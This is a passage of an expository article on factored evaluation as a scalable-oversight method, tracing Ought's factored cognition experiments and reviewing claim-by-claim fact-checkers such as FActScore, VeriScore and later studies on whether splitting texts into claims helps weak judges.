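# Long-form fact-checking as a test case for factored evaluation

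## Factored evaluation and how claim-by-claim fact-checking works

Factored evaluation is a method for judging a long or difficult answer in parts. Someone divides the answer into pieces, a judge (a person or an AI model) gives a verdict on each piece while seeing little of the rest, and a rule combines those verdicts into one verdict on the whole. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Today it is most often used for a more modest purpose, in software that checks AI-written text for factual errors one claim at a time. Researchers routinely use such software to compare language models, so it is a natural source of evidence on the larger proposal. That evidence may overstate how well the method works on other tasks, because factual claims are unusually easy to separate and look up, whereas the steps of an argument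 or a plan depend on one another.

### The supervision problem

A long report written by an AI research agent may draw on dozens of papers and contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single claim can take a specialist hours, according to Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) in *DeepFact*. To measure how accurately specialists check such claims, they recruited PhD-level researchers in fields such as control theory and public health. Each researcher posed questions from an area in which they had published, and the team hid test claims with known answers among the sentences to be checked. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists missed between about a quarter and about half of the errors.

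The same people did much better when they audited the verdicts and evidence of AI agents. Over four rounds with increasingly capable agents, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. People who cannot answer a question from scratch can often settle a narrower dispute when given the evidence.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI outputs that the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. Poor supervision can affect training as well as leave errors in reports. Developers train AI systems on feedback, and if nobody can evaluate a system's work properly, that feedback may train it towards the wrong objective. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, presents scalable oversight as a guard against this risk.

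### Where the idea came from

Factored evaluation grew out of factored cognition, a broader proposal that people or machines could do any hard thinking, not only evaluation, by splitting it into many small tasks that share little context. The non-profit Ought set out the proposal in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. A participant receives a question, a workspace and perhaps 15 minutes. She can reply, take notes, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different participant with a fresh workspace, who can ask further sub-questions. The result is a tree of questions and answers in which nobody needs to hold the whole problem in mind.

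Ought wanted to record this kind of work and train AI systems to imitate it. Such a system would reach its conclusions through steps that people endorsed, and a large enough tree might solve problems beyond any one participant. The plan depended on the answer to a question that the talk left open: "How decomposable is cognitive work?" One hard case from the talk was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader solves it with concepts and hunches built up over the earlier exercises, and it is not obvious how to pass those on to a stranger who has 15 minutes.

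The first group experiments, in late 2018, used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

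In March 2019 Ought switched from solving problems in parts to evaluating answers in parts. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives the reasons. If experts or trained systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from fragments. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. The trees of subproblems needed to solve anything interesting had also become extremely large. Finally, a learning system can imitate a record of good work, but it can't learn from that record which of two imperfect attempts is better. An evaluation provides that comparison.

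A talk from the same year, Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, introduced the term "factored evaluation" with the example of somebody deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Two experts give opposite answers, and she cannot tell which to believe. But she can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and check an answer about which factors they discuss. That helps her judge a list of factors worth considering, which in turn helps her judge the final recommendation. In factored evaluation, the judge assesses the answer to a hard question using answers to easier sub-questions, assesses those answers in the same way, and stops at questions she can decide directly. Ought wanted to use the judge's choices as a reward, so that an expert or AI system optimizing only for that reward would have an incentive to answer honestly, even when the question was too hard for the judge.

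Ought tested this with a judge who could read at most 650 characters, while two experts read a whole music review. One expert was honest and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible falsehood. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which opened a new contest before a new judge. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and one tree of questions was still unfinished after more than two months, 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments. One strategy that participants devised, called "Claim Validation", splits each expert's answer into distinct claims and has the experts supply evidence for each. Automated fact-checkers took a similar approach a few years later.

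Two other oversight methods resemble factored evaluation. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge picks the winner. Ought (2020), reporting an experiment on stepwise judgement of short arguments, says the main difference is how much the judge sees, which is usually the entire exchange in a debate but a single step in factored evaluation. Factored evaluation can also include an opponent, as Ought's experiment did with a dishonest expert. Process supervision rewards a system during training for its individual reasoning steps instead of only for the outcome. Factored evaluation, by contrast, is a way for a judge to reach a verdict, and a judge can apply it to a finished text without any record of how the author reasoned.

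### From a text to a score

Automated fact-checking took its unit from outside the research on factored evaluation. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) use the "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information, which they liken to a unit from research on summarisation. They wanted to measure language models, not to supervise systems stronger than the judge. Long answers are hard to score because they mix truth and error, often within a sentence. In biographies by ChatGPT, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. A single verdict on the whole biography, or even on a sentence, hides most of this mixing.

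First, a language model reads a few worked examples and a sentence from the text, then lists the claims in that sentence. A claim here is a short statement that can be true or false by itself.

Next, the system rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "He joined the team in 1975" can't be checked without knowing who he is and which team he joined, so the system replaces pronouns with names and adds any other context the judge needs. Researchers call this decontextualisation, and evaluators differ in how far they take it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares two systems from 2024. SAFE resolves pronouns and vague references in a separate step, while VeriScore includes times and places in the claim as it extracts it. The paper's example is a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the claim is shortened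 to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the judge may compare it with a figure for another year or territory. But if a single claim keeps every qualification, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even when the population figure is correct.

The system then looks for evidence. FActScore's automatic version searches Wikipedia using the person's name and the claim, and takes the five most relevant passages. Most later evaluators search the web instead. A judge model reads the evidence and the claim and answers the question "True or False?"

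What remains is arithmetic. For a response $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C],$$

that is, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered instead of declining. The formula rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close, and they warn against using the score on nuanced or debatable material.

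Human annotators following the same procedure gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, which was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so an automatic version was developed. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt that version with openly available models in place of the original commercial ones. The scores were lower, but the ranking of ten language models stayed the same.

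### A worked example

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, print part of an AI-written biography of Ted Thompson, an American football executive, with the claims that VeriScore's procedure draws from it. Lightly reworded, they are these:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ted Thompson was an American football executive. | Supported |
| Ted Thompson was general manager of the Green Bay Packers from 2005 to 2017. | Supported |
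| Ted Thompson's date and place of birth were December 17, 1953, and Fleming, Colorado. | Unsupported |
| Ted Thompson played college football for the University of Utah. | Unsupported |
| The Houston Oilers chose Ted Thompson in the tenth round of the 1975 NFL Draft. | Supported |
| Ted Thompson was a linebacker for the Houston Oilers. | Supported |
| Ted Thompson had a short career with the New England Patriots. | Unsupported |

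Four claims out of seven have support, so the score is 4/7, or 57%.

The third claim combines a date and a place. A stricter splitter would separate them and get eight claims. The score would then be 50% if both details are wrong and 62.5% if only one is, even though the biography and the evidence are the same. The sixth claim is an example of decontextualisation. The biography says that the Oilers drafted Thompson and that he then played as a linebacker, without quite naming the team he played for, so the splitter filled in the team. That is a sensible reading and makes the claim easier to check, but the judge then evaluates a sentence that the author did not exactly write.

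Dividing by the number of claims also favours short responses. Thompson's biography would have scored 100% if it had stopped after the second claim. Several later evaluators therefore combine precision $P$, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure $R$ of how much information the response gives. In VeriFastScore, $R$ is the number of claims divided by $K$, the median number of claims across responses, and is capped at 1. The final score is $2PR/(P+R)$. If $K$ were 14, Thompson's seven claims would give $R=0.5$ and a score of 0.53.

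This removes the reward for brevity, but $R$ only counts claims, so false ones raise it as much as true ones. It would also miss the kind of omission that Min and colleagues illustrate with a biography of Mary I of England, which is almost entirely accurate but never explains how Mary got back into the line of succession and became queen. Checking the listed claims one by one could not reveal this omission, because the missing claim is not on the list.

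### The evaluators of 2025 and 2026

Some of the later changes were made to save time and computation. For an average response of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract 23 claims, then runs 23 searches and 23 verifications, for a total of about 60 calls and 100 seconds. VeriFastScore replaces the separate model calls with one call to a small model, which reads the whole response and all the evidence together and writes out the claims with their verdicts. It is 6.6 times faster overall, and its scores for individual responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. It still produces a list of labeled claims, but no judge considers any claim in isolation, so it is no longer factored evaluation by the definition above. It is a model trained to imitate a factored evaluator's verdicts, which is similar to what Ought had hoped to do with its recorded workspaces.

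Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, checked 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found fault with 39. Some were too vague to verify and others repeated an earlier claim. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions and weights claims by risk, reports problems in 11 of 120 sampled segments from its own splitter, most of them minor. The *FaStfact* figure is weak evidence because it comes from one answer, and a reader who counts every repetition will find more faults than one who looks for changes of meaning. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that the quality of the split depends heavily on the system and the text.

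FaStfact addresses this by extracting claims from several sentences at once, so that the splitter has the context to recognize repetitions and references. The same model also judges whether each claim is true before any search. If its confidence is high enough, the system accepts that verdict. Otherwise, the system fetches whole web pages, whereas earlier evaluators used only the short snippets in search results.

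*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps the sentence as the normal unit. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, checks simple sentences whole, and splits a sentence only if its map is long or has disconnected parts. Even then, the judge is given the full sentence. If any part is refuted, the whole sentence counts as refuted, which is stricter than averaging the results.

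TriQua keeps the small units but attaches their context. It stores the French population figure as a core statement with separate qualifiers for the year and the territory. The judge sees all three together and marks whichever is wrong, so an incorrect year counts as one error out of three units. TriQua is only slightly more accurate than VeriScore. With the main model that Liu and colleagues tested, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

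Huang and colleagues built an evaluator for expert reports that reads the entire report before judging a sentence, then searches in several rounds, querying the documents it finds with follow-up questions. On their own benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Because the two evaluators differ in both context and search method, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

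Almost all of these systems show the judge, or at least the splitter, more of the surrounding text than FActScore did. Factored evaluation, as Ought defines it, tightly limits what each judge may see, and people building fact-checkers have found reasons to loosen that limit.

### Which parts are factored evaluation

Claim-by-claim fact-checking is a shallow form of factored evaluation. It splits a text into claims, makes each one readable on its own, judges them separately and combines the verdicts. Ought's trees could have many levels, with a judge at each level weighing the answers from below. A fact-checker usually has a single layer of claims and combines the verdicts with a formula rather than a judge.

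Retrieval helps in a different way, by giving the judge information it lacked. A judge of the undivided text could use the same information. Splitting makes searching easier, because a short claim is a more precise query than a paragraph, but a system can also search on whole sentences, as VeriFastScore does.

Min and colleagues showed that a judge model's accuracy depends heavily on retrieved evidence by testing it on the same claims with and without passages from Wikipedia. Without the passages, ChatGPT as judge rated InstructGPT's biographies 82.1% accurate, while human annotators had rated them 42.5%. With the passages, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%. A smaller judge, a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, did little better than guessing without evidence. It rated both InstructGPT and ChatGPT at about 50% and ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three, last. Even with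 the passages, it overrated ChatGPT by 17 points.

Both conditions used short, separate claims, but that alone did not make either judge reliable. The comparison does not show how much splitting the text helps once the judge has the evidence. Testing this would require giving the same judge the same passages along with the whole text instead of separate claims.

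## Whether splitting a text into claims is what makes fact-checking work

Claim-by-claim fact-checkers are useful, but that alone does not show that factored evaluation works, because they also search for evidence and report a kind of score that other methods don't produce. The argument from fact-checking to the supervision of strong AI systems has four premises:

1. A judge can check each claim correctly without seeing the rest of the text.
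2. The combined verdicts are more accurate than the whole-text baseline, which is the verdict of the same judge, with the same evidence, on the undivided text.
3. The gain comes from the splitting, and not from better search or from a score defined claim by claim.
4. Whatever produces the gain is also present in harder outputs, such as arguments, plans and research.

People who regard fact-checking as a special case can agree that most factual claims make sense alone and that checking them separately sometimes beats the whole-text baseline. But they deny that the gain carries over to harder outputs. They think splitting helps with facts only because a fact is easy to check once you have the right evidence, so they accept only part of the premise that splitting produces the gain. A harsher critic could deny that splitting improves accuracy even for facts, which would leave no gain to generalize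 to other tasks.

Experiments on fact-checkers can show whether splitting a text into claims improves accuracy and what causes the improvement, but only if the scoring doesn't itself favor splitting. FActScore's reference score comes from human annotators who label claims one at a time. Someone who reads a whole biography and calls it "mostly right" will match that reference worse than a method that lists claims, even if both noticed the same errors. A fair test needs to score methods on a judgment about the whole text, such as whether a summary contains any error.

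### Cheap checkability

Take a claim $a$ and let $E_a$ be the smallest body of evidence that settles it. For the claim that Ted Thompson played college football for the University of Utah, $E_a$ might be one sentence from an encyclopedia. The claim is cheaply checkable for a judge $J$ if two conditions hold:

$$\text{cost}\big(J(a,E_a)\big)\le c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[J(a,E_a)\text{ is correct}\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

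where $c$ is a small budget and $\varepsilon$ a small error rate. In words, a judge who already has the evidence that the claim needs can settle it quickly and will rarely be wrong.

This definition leaves out the effort of finding $E_a$, which can be large even when the check is trivial. It also leaves out whether the judge can understand the claim without the surrounding text (separability). These need separate treatment. For example, the evidence for a line in a difficult proof may be the three lines above it, which take no effort to find, yet checking the step could take a mathematician a day. By contrast, the claim that nobody has published a certain result before is easy to understand, but no short passage settles it.

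Checking an ordinary fact takes little time. VeriScore uses roughly four seconds of model time per claim, based on timings from Rajendhran and colleagues. The specialists recruited by Huang and colleagues could need hours to check one claim from an expert report. Reliability is harder to measure because experimenters seldom give the judge exactly the evidence a claim needs. They usually provide the top search results, and the judge has to find the relevant sentence.

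### Elicit's test with the evidence held fixed

An early experiment avoids both the search problem and the scoring trap. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) looked for unsupported statements in summaries. They worked at Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarizes academic papers. In its announcement of *Factored Verification*, Elicit presented the method as an application of factored cognition and said it lets weak models supervise stronger ones.

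A language model splits the summary into claims. A judge model then reads each claim with the source and gives a probability $p_i$ that the source supports it. The probability that the whole summary is sound is the product

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,$$

and the system flags the summary if $P$ falls below a threshold. Multiplying is correct only if the claims are right or wrong independently of one another, which George and Stuhlmüller assume for simplicity. ChatGPT did not reveal probabilities, so with ChatGPT as judge each $p_i$ was either 0 or 1. In that case the product amounts to a weakest-link rule, which accepts the whole only if every part passes.

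George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs a document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle error. The judge, ChatGPT, received the source document, so it didn't have to search for evidence, and the correct answer applied to the whole summary. ChatGPT was right 61.2% of the time when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary, and 71.2% of the time when the summary was split into claims. When it wrote out and verified every claim within a single prompt, it was right 63.3% of the time, so about eight of the ten points appeared only when each claim had its own prompt. This is good evidence that checking claims in isolation accounted for some of the improvement for this judge.

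GPT-4, the stronger model, gained little from splitting. It scored 75.5% on whole summaries and 76.2% with splitting, a difference small enough to be chance. The two conditions also differed in method, since the split version used the base model's probability of a "Yes" while the whole-summary version used written reasoning.

A second experiment used 200 real search queries. For each query, a model summarized eight abstracts and cited the papers behind its statements. To save computation, George and Stuhlmüller treated each sentence as a claim and showed the judge only the abstracts that the sentence cited, so the citations had already selected the evidence for each claim. The system collected its objections to unsupported sentences and asked the model to revise the summary. This lowered the estimated number of unsupported statements per GPT-4 summary from 0.84 to 0.46. Elicit reports that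 detected errors rose by 37% when GPT-4 instead criticized its summary as a whole and then revised it.

That contrast is weaker evidence than the HaluEval result. The objections and the count of remaining errors came from the same claim-by-claim method, so the count would leave out any errors that the method tends to miss. When George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts, they agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only two thirds of the "unsupported" ones, and they scaled their estimates down to match. Elicit also found that critiques worked better when a stronger model wrote them, while weaker models could write and revise the summaries, which is the opposite of a weak model supervising a strong one.

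### Weak judges gain and stronger ones often lose

The gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 was part of a wider pattern. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared fact-checking with and without splitting the text into claims on four datasets. WiCE contains statements from Wikipedia, ClaimDecomp contains political claims that journalists had rated, FELM contains short ChatGPT answers about world knowledge, and BingChat contains much longer answers from Microsoft's chatbot. The judges were AlignScore and MiniCheck, two models built to compare a statement with a source, and GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI.

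The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. A judge that guessed at random would score about 50.

| Dataset and judge | Unsplit | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
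| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On WiCE, the weak judge gained about two points with the best splitter, while the strong judge lost between three and nine. The FELM results are less consistent. GPT-4o-mini lost points with two splitters but gained two with VeriScore's. Hu and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of texts in a class that a judge identifies with how often it is correct when it assigns that class. Splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 on FELM from 48 to about 68 but barely changed its balanced accuracy, which suggests that splitting mainly changed how often MiniCheck gave each verdict.

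To explain the pattern, they write $A(k)$ for a judge's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. The original text has complexity $k_o$, and the claims taken from it have a lower average complexity $k_d$. A single search introduces error at rate $e_r$. Splitting requires many searches, whose combined error rate is $E_r$, and the splitter makes mistakes of its own at rate $E_d$. Then

$$A_{\text{unsplit}}=A(k_o)(1-e_r),\qquad A_{\text{split}}=A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r).$$

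Splitting helps if the judge improves enough on the simpler claims to make up for the extra errors. Suppose that $e_r$ and $E_d$ are 5% and $E_r$ is 15%. If a weak judge is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 75% on single claims, splitting raises overall accuracy from 57% to about 61%. A judge who is right 85% of the time on whole texts can't gain from splitting, because even perfect judgments on single claims would leave overall accuracy at 81%, the same as without splitting. These figures are invented. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so the formula is a plausible but untested explanation of the pattern.

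It does predict that splitting should help more with longer texts, and their most detailed experiment supports this. The experiment used 3,000 excerpts of one to nine sentences from BingChat answers, and GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence excerpts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. So the best result for long excerpts came from pieces larger than a sentence.

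In a simpler test, the researchers put the preceding sentences in front of each WiCE statement. MiniCheck's score without splitting fell from 80.0 to 55.5, and splitting then raised it by at most one point. This test is less convincing because they kept the original labels even though the added sentences could contain unsupported statements, so some of the drop may reflect wrong labels.

Bad splitting also explains some of the losses. Splitters dropped necessary context, left references vague, produced redundant fragments or changed the meaning. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for these mistakes and redo the split. On FELM, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score with FActScore's splitter from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 it scored without splitting. However, the model that fixed the splits was stronger than the judge, and someone supervising a system stronger than any available helper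 would not have such a model.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting, because the unsplit text got only one search while each claim got its own. Splitting therefore brought in more evidence and more irrelevant material. MiniCheck did worse on WiCE when the text was split, despite the extra searches, but the gains elsewhere could come from those searches as much as from the simpler claims.

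Two later projects tried to find the right size of claim for a given judge. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that judges differ in the claim size they handle best, which is often not the smallest. One 7-billion-parameter judge was most confident about claims containing two facts each. The team trained a small model to decide at each step whether to keep splitting, which raised accuracy by 0.12 on average over fixed splitting rules.

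In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues trained a splitter on feedback from the judge and from a checklist of good splitting. Across six test settings, it averaged about 8 claims per text and an F1 of 71.8, compared with 23 claims and 65.5 for FActScore's method. Both projects mostly compare one way of splitting with another, so their results are better evidence about how to split a text than about whether splitting helps.

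One of Magomere and colleagues' comparisons comes close to an unsplit baseline. On BingChat, the splitter from Lu and colleagues left answers almost whole, with fewer than two pieces each. The judge recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. With Magomere and colleagues' own splitter, which made about 31 claims per answer, the figures were 61% and 50%. The two systems used different judge models, so the splitting may not explain the whole difference. Magomere and colleagues suggest that searching on a large piece of text seldom turns up evidence against one detail in it. If so, splitting helped by producing better search queries, and a judge that reads the whole text could use those results too.

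### When the evidence matches the claim

An experimenter can separate the effect of splitting from the effect of search by fixing the evidence in advance. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 complex claims that had circulated on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Each claim came with news articles from around the time of the event, and three doctoral students marked the sentences in those articles that settled each sub-claim.

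The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model named Qwen3-14B, then classified each original claim as true or false. In one arrangement, it was given each sub-claim with the sentences that the students had marked for it. In the other, the full set of articles for the original claim was repeated after every sub-claim. The sub-claims came with correct verdicts, verdicts predicted by a model, or no verdicts. When the claims were not split, the judge's F1 was 0.564.

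| Verdicts on the sub-claims | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The judge got its best result, 0.627, when students had matched the evidence to the sub-claims and supplied the correct verdicts. This suggests that a judge would gain only modestly even if others had already checked the sub-claims perfectly. With the same matched evidence but no verdicts, the judge did slightly worse than it had on the undivided claim. Correct verdicts with repeated evidence improved F1, but the improvement could be due to chance.

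An automatic fact-checker usually has predicted verdicts and unsorted evidence, and that combination gave the worst result, 0.434. Several features of the design may exaggerate the drop. Akhter and colleagues appear to have run the predicted-verdict conditions on a smaller test set. The prompt also repeated all the articles after every sub-claim, which made it very long and cluttered. A system that judged each sub-claim separately would avoid this. The final judge saw the original claim and all its parts together, so only the predicted verdicts came from isolated judgements.

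Those isolated judgements were poor. Qwen3-14B judged each sub-claim against the full set of articles and recognized only 31% of the false ones. When it called a sub-claim false, it was right 28% of the time. Short sub-claims about ordinary news events, like these, are easy to check only if the judge has the relevant evidence, and here Qwen had to find it among several articles. Akhter and colleagues did not test Qwen on sub-claims with only the marked sentences, because a journalist would not have them. Their results therefore don't show whether Qwen failed to find the right sentence or failed to interpret it.

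Two other datasets had no marked sentences, so Akhter and colleagues could only test splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and has several sources per claim, F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, where each claim has a single source, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance. Listing the parts without changing the evidence therefore helped a little on the Twitter claims but not on these two datasets.

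### Checking claims without separate calls

VeriFastScore reads everything in a single pass, yet its scores stay close to those of VeriScore, which makes a separate call for each claim. The two correlate at 0.94 for the average scores of whole language models and 0.80 for individual responses. This suggests that isolating each claim isn't essential, because if it were, the single-pass evaluator should do much worse. However, when Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task with three worked examples and no further training, its correlation with VeriScore for individual responses was only 0.33.

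GPT-4o's result mostly reflects its failure to produce the expected list of claims. GPT-4o missed 71% of the claims that VeriScore had listed and listed none for 29% of the responses. The result appears to support separate calls, and it fits the 63.3% that ChatGPT scored when it had to list and check claims in one prompt, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o could tell an accurate response from an inaccurate one.

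VeriFastScore's agreement with VeriScore also doesn't prove that it is accurate, since Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on VeriScore's output. Some of its disagreements are improvements, but they still count against it in the correlation. For example, one response said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms and marked it unsupported. VeriFastScore kept the original meaning and marked the claim supported.

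A model can therefore reproduce most of VeriScore's verdicts without checking each claim in a separate call, but separate calls may still have mattered for creating the training data. Developers could use a slow process that checks claims separately to produce training examples and, if the examples are good, a fast single-pass model for everyday work. Factored evaluation would still have a role in training, but the final system would be only as reliable as the process it imitates.

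Some checks also do without the list of claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its training method with two rewards for factual accuracy. One adds up VeriScore's verdicts on separate claims, with further terms for detail and relevance. The other retrieves documents and checks whether the response contradicts them anywhere. This all-or-nothing reward comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which also uses a VeriScore reward as a baseline. The contradiction check judges the text as a whole, and a fair test of splitting needs to compare it with this kind of judgement.

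### Stronger judges in 2026

Most of the judges so far were small or are now several years old. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared prompts using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as fully, partially or not supported by the reference. One prompt contained instructions to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. Another contained instructions to judge the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

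Splitting did as well or better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. The claim list raised Gemini Flash Lite's score from 93.0% to 96.3% and Sonnet 4.6's from 94.5% to 97.5%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 improved by a point or less, which could be chance. So the weakest judge was not the only one with a clear gain, though all four already scored above 90% on the undivided answer.

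The order reversed on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, where all four judges did 7 to 16 points better with the whole-answer prompt. Zhang made the partial answers for this test by keeping only half of the reference's answers. As with the biography of Mary I, a list of the claims in an answer does not show what is missing. Asking explicitly for completeness did not close the gap.

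Splitting the reference closed the gap. When the judge listed the claims in the reference and looked for each in the candidate, Opus 4.6 reached 97.5% on ASQA, against 85.0% with the whole-answer prompt and 77.8% when it split the candidate. The test is artificial, however, because the "incomplete" label means that half the reference is missing, and this prompt has the judge check for almost exactly that. Zhang personally labeled 60 of the answers, and nine of those originally labeled incomplete seemed acceptable. Under Zhang's labels, splitting the candidate beat the whole-answer prompt for all three judges tested, but only by one or two answers.

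Every condition used a single call, so this experiment tests the instruction to list claims, not the effect of checking each claim in a separate call. In Elicit's experiment, the same instruction accounted for only two of the ten points ChatGPT gained. Separate calls might therefore help the newer judges more than Zhang's results suggest. But those judges have less room to improve at catching simple contradictions, and checking claims separately would not show them what an answer leaves out.

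*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests whether judges can sort evidence for themselves. Some of its claims have evidence on both sides and should be judged "conflicting", but judges often choose "supported" or "refuted". Each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then received its own list in a fresh context and gave a verdict. Three of the four judges took sides less often. This removed 17 unjustified decisions to take a side but added 11 unjustified findings of conflict. The judges had become more likely to answer "conflicting" without getting better at recognising when that was correct.

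### Who sorts the evidence

For oversight, the gain from splitting for weak judges matters more than the loss for strong ones. Anyone supervising a system more capable than themselves is a weak judge of its work. A judge's strength also depends on the task. Judges that do well on one sentence do much worse on nine, and Hu and colleagues found splitting most useful at that length. As AI outputs get longer and harder, more judges will be in the position of ChatGPT, which gained ten points from splitting on HaluEval. On this reading, MiniCheck's losses are not an objection to splitting, because nobody needs to split a text that the judge can already handle.

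The gains from splitting are often small, though. With its best splitter, AlignScore reached 56.9 on WiCE, 23 points below MiniCheck without splitting. Switching to a better judge, if one is available, would help far more than splitting. Otherwise, a judge that does slightly better than guessing on each claim is of little use to a supervisor, particularly since errors can accumulate when many verdicts are combined.

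The larger difficulty is that the successful cases relied on evidence that somebody had already sorted. Wikipedia has a page for each person in FActScore's biographies. The summaries in Elicit's second experiment cited an abstract for each statement, and Akhter and colleagues had students mark the relevant sentences. HaluEval is a partial exception, because ChatGPT had to find the relevant passage for each claim itself, but it had only one document to search, and that document contained everything it needed. When Qwen had to find the evidence among several articles, its verdicts on sub-claims were poor, and passing those verdicts on with the unsorted articles made the final judgement worse than it was without splitting.

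Splitting can therefore help a weak judge only if the evidence is already sorted by part, or if there is so little of it that the judge can sort it alone. This favours the view that fact-checking is a special case but does not settle it, because some harder outputs may also come with sorted evidence, and people can pay to have evidence sorted.

In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), domain experts do the laborious part of the checking in advance. They write short assertions and verify that each one follows from an office document, sometimes after intermediate calculations. Three recent models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judge answers about the document by voting on one assertion at a time. The models never see the document. They only have to compare an answer with an assertion already verified as correct, which takes little work.

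## When parts can be judged separately

Unlike the experts who wrote assertions for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, most authors write for someone who will read the whole text. People who defend checking such texts in pieces often call factual claims "independent", a word that covers three different properties. A text can have one without the others, and factored evaluation doesn't need all three.

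### Three meanings of "independent"

Separability means that a judge can reach the correct verdict on a part without seeing the other parts. Few parts of an ordinary text are separable without any help, so the useful question is how much help the judge needs. Let $T$ be the whole text, $a_i$ one of its parts, and $v(a_i\mid T)$ the verdict that a careful judge would reach after reading everything. The interface $I_i$ is the smallest amount of information about the rest of the text for which

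$$v(a_i\mid I_i)=v(a_i\mid T).$$

For "He joined the team in 1975", the interface is the two missing names, which decontextualisation writes into the claim.

Statistical independence means that the truth of one part carries no information about the truth of another:

$$\Pr(a_i\text{ is true}\mid a_j\text{ is true})=\Pr(a_i\text{ is true}).$$

Claims that can be judged separately may not be statistically independent. A judge can check "Marie was born in Lyon" without seeing "Marie was born in France", but if the first is true, the second must be too. Elicit relied on statistical independence when it multiplied probabilities.

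Additivity is about the whole text. Let $q_i$ be 1 if part $i$ is good and 0 if it is bad, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that part. The quality of the whole is additive if

$$Q=\sum_i w_i q_i.$$

FActScore uses this formula with equal weights. It implies that correcting a part always improves the text by the same amount, whatever the state of the other parts. An interaction term breaks that rule. With two parts,

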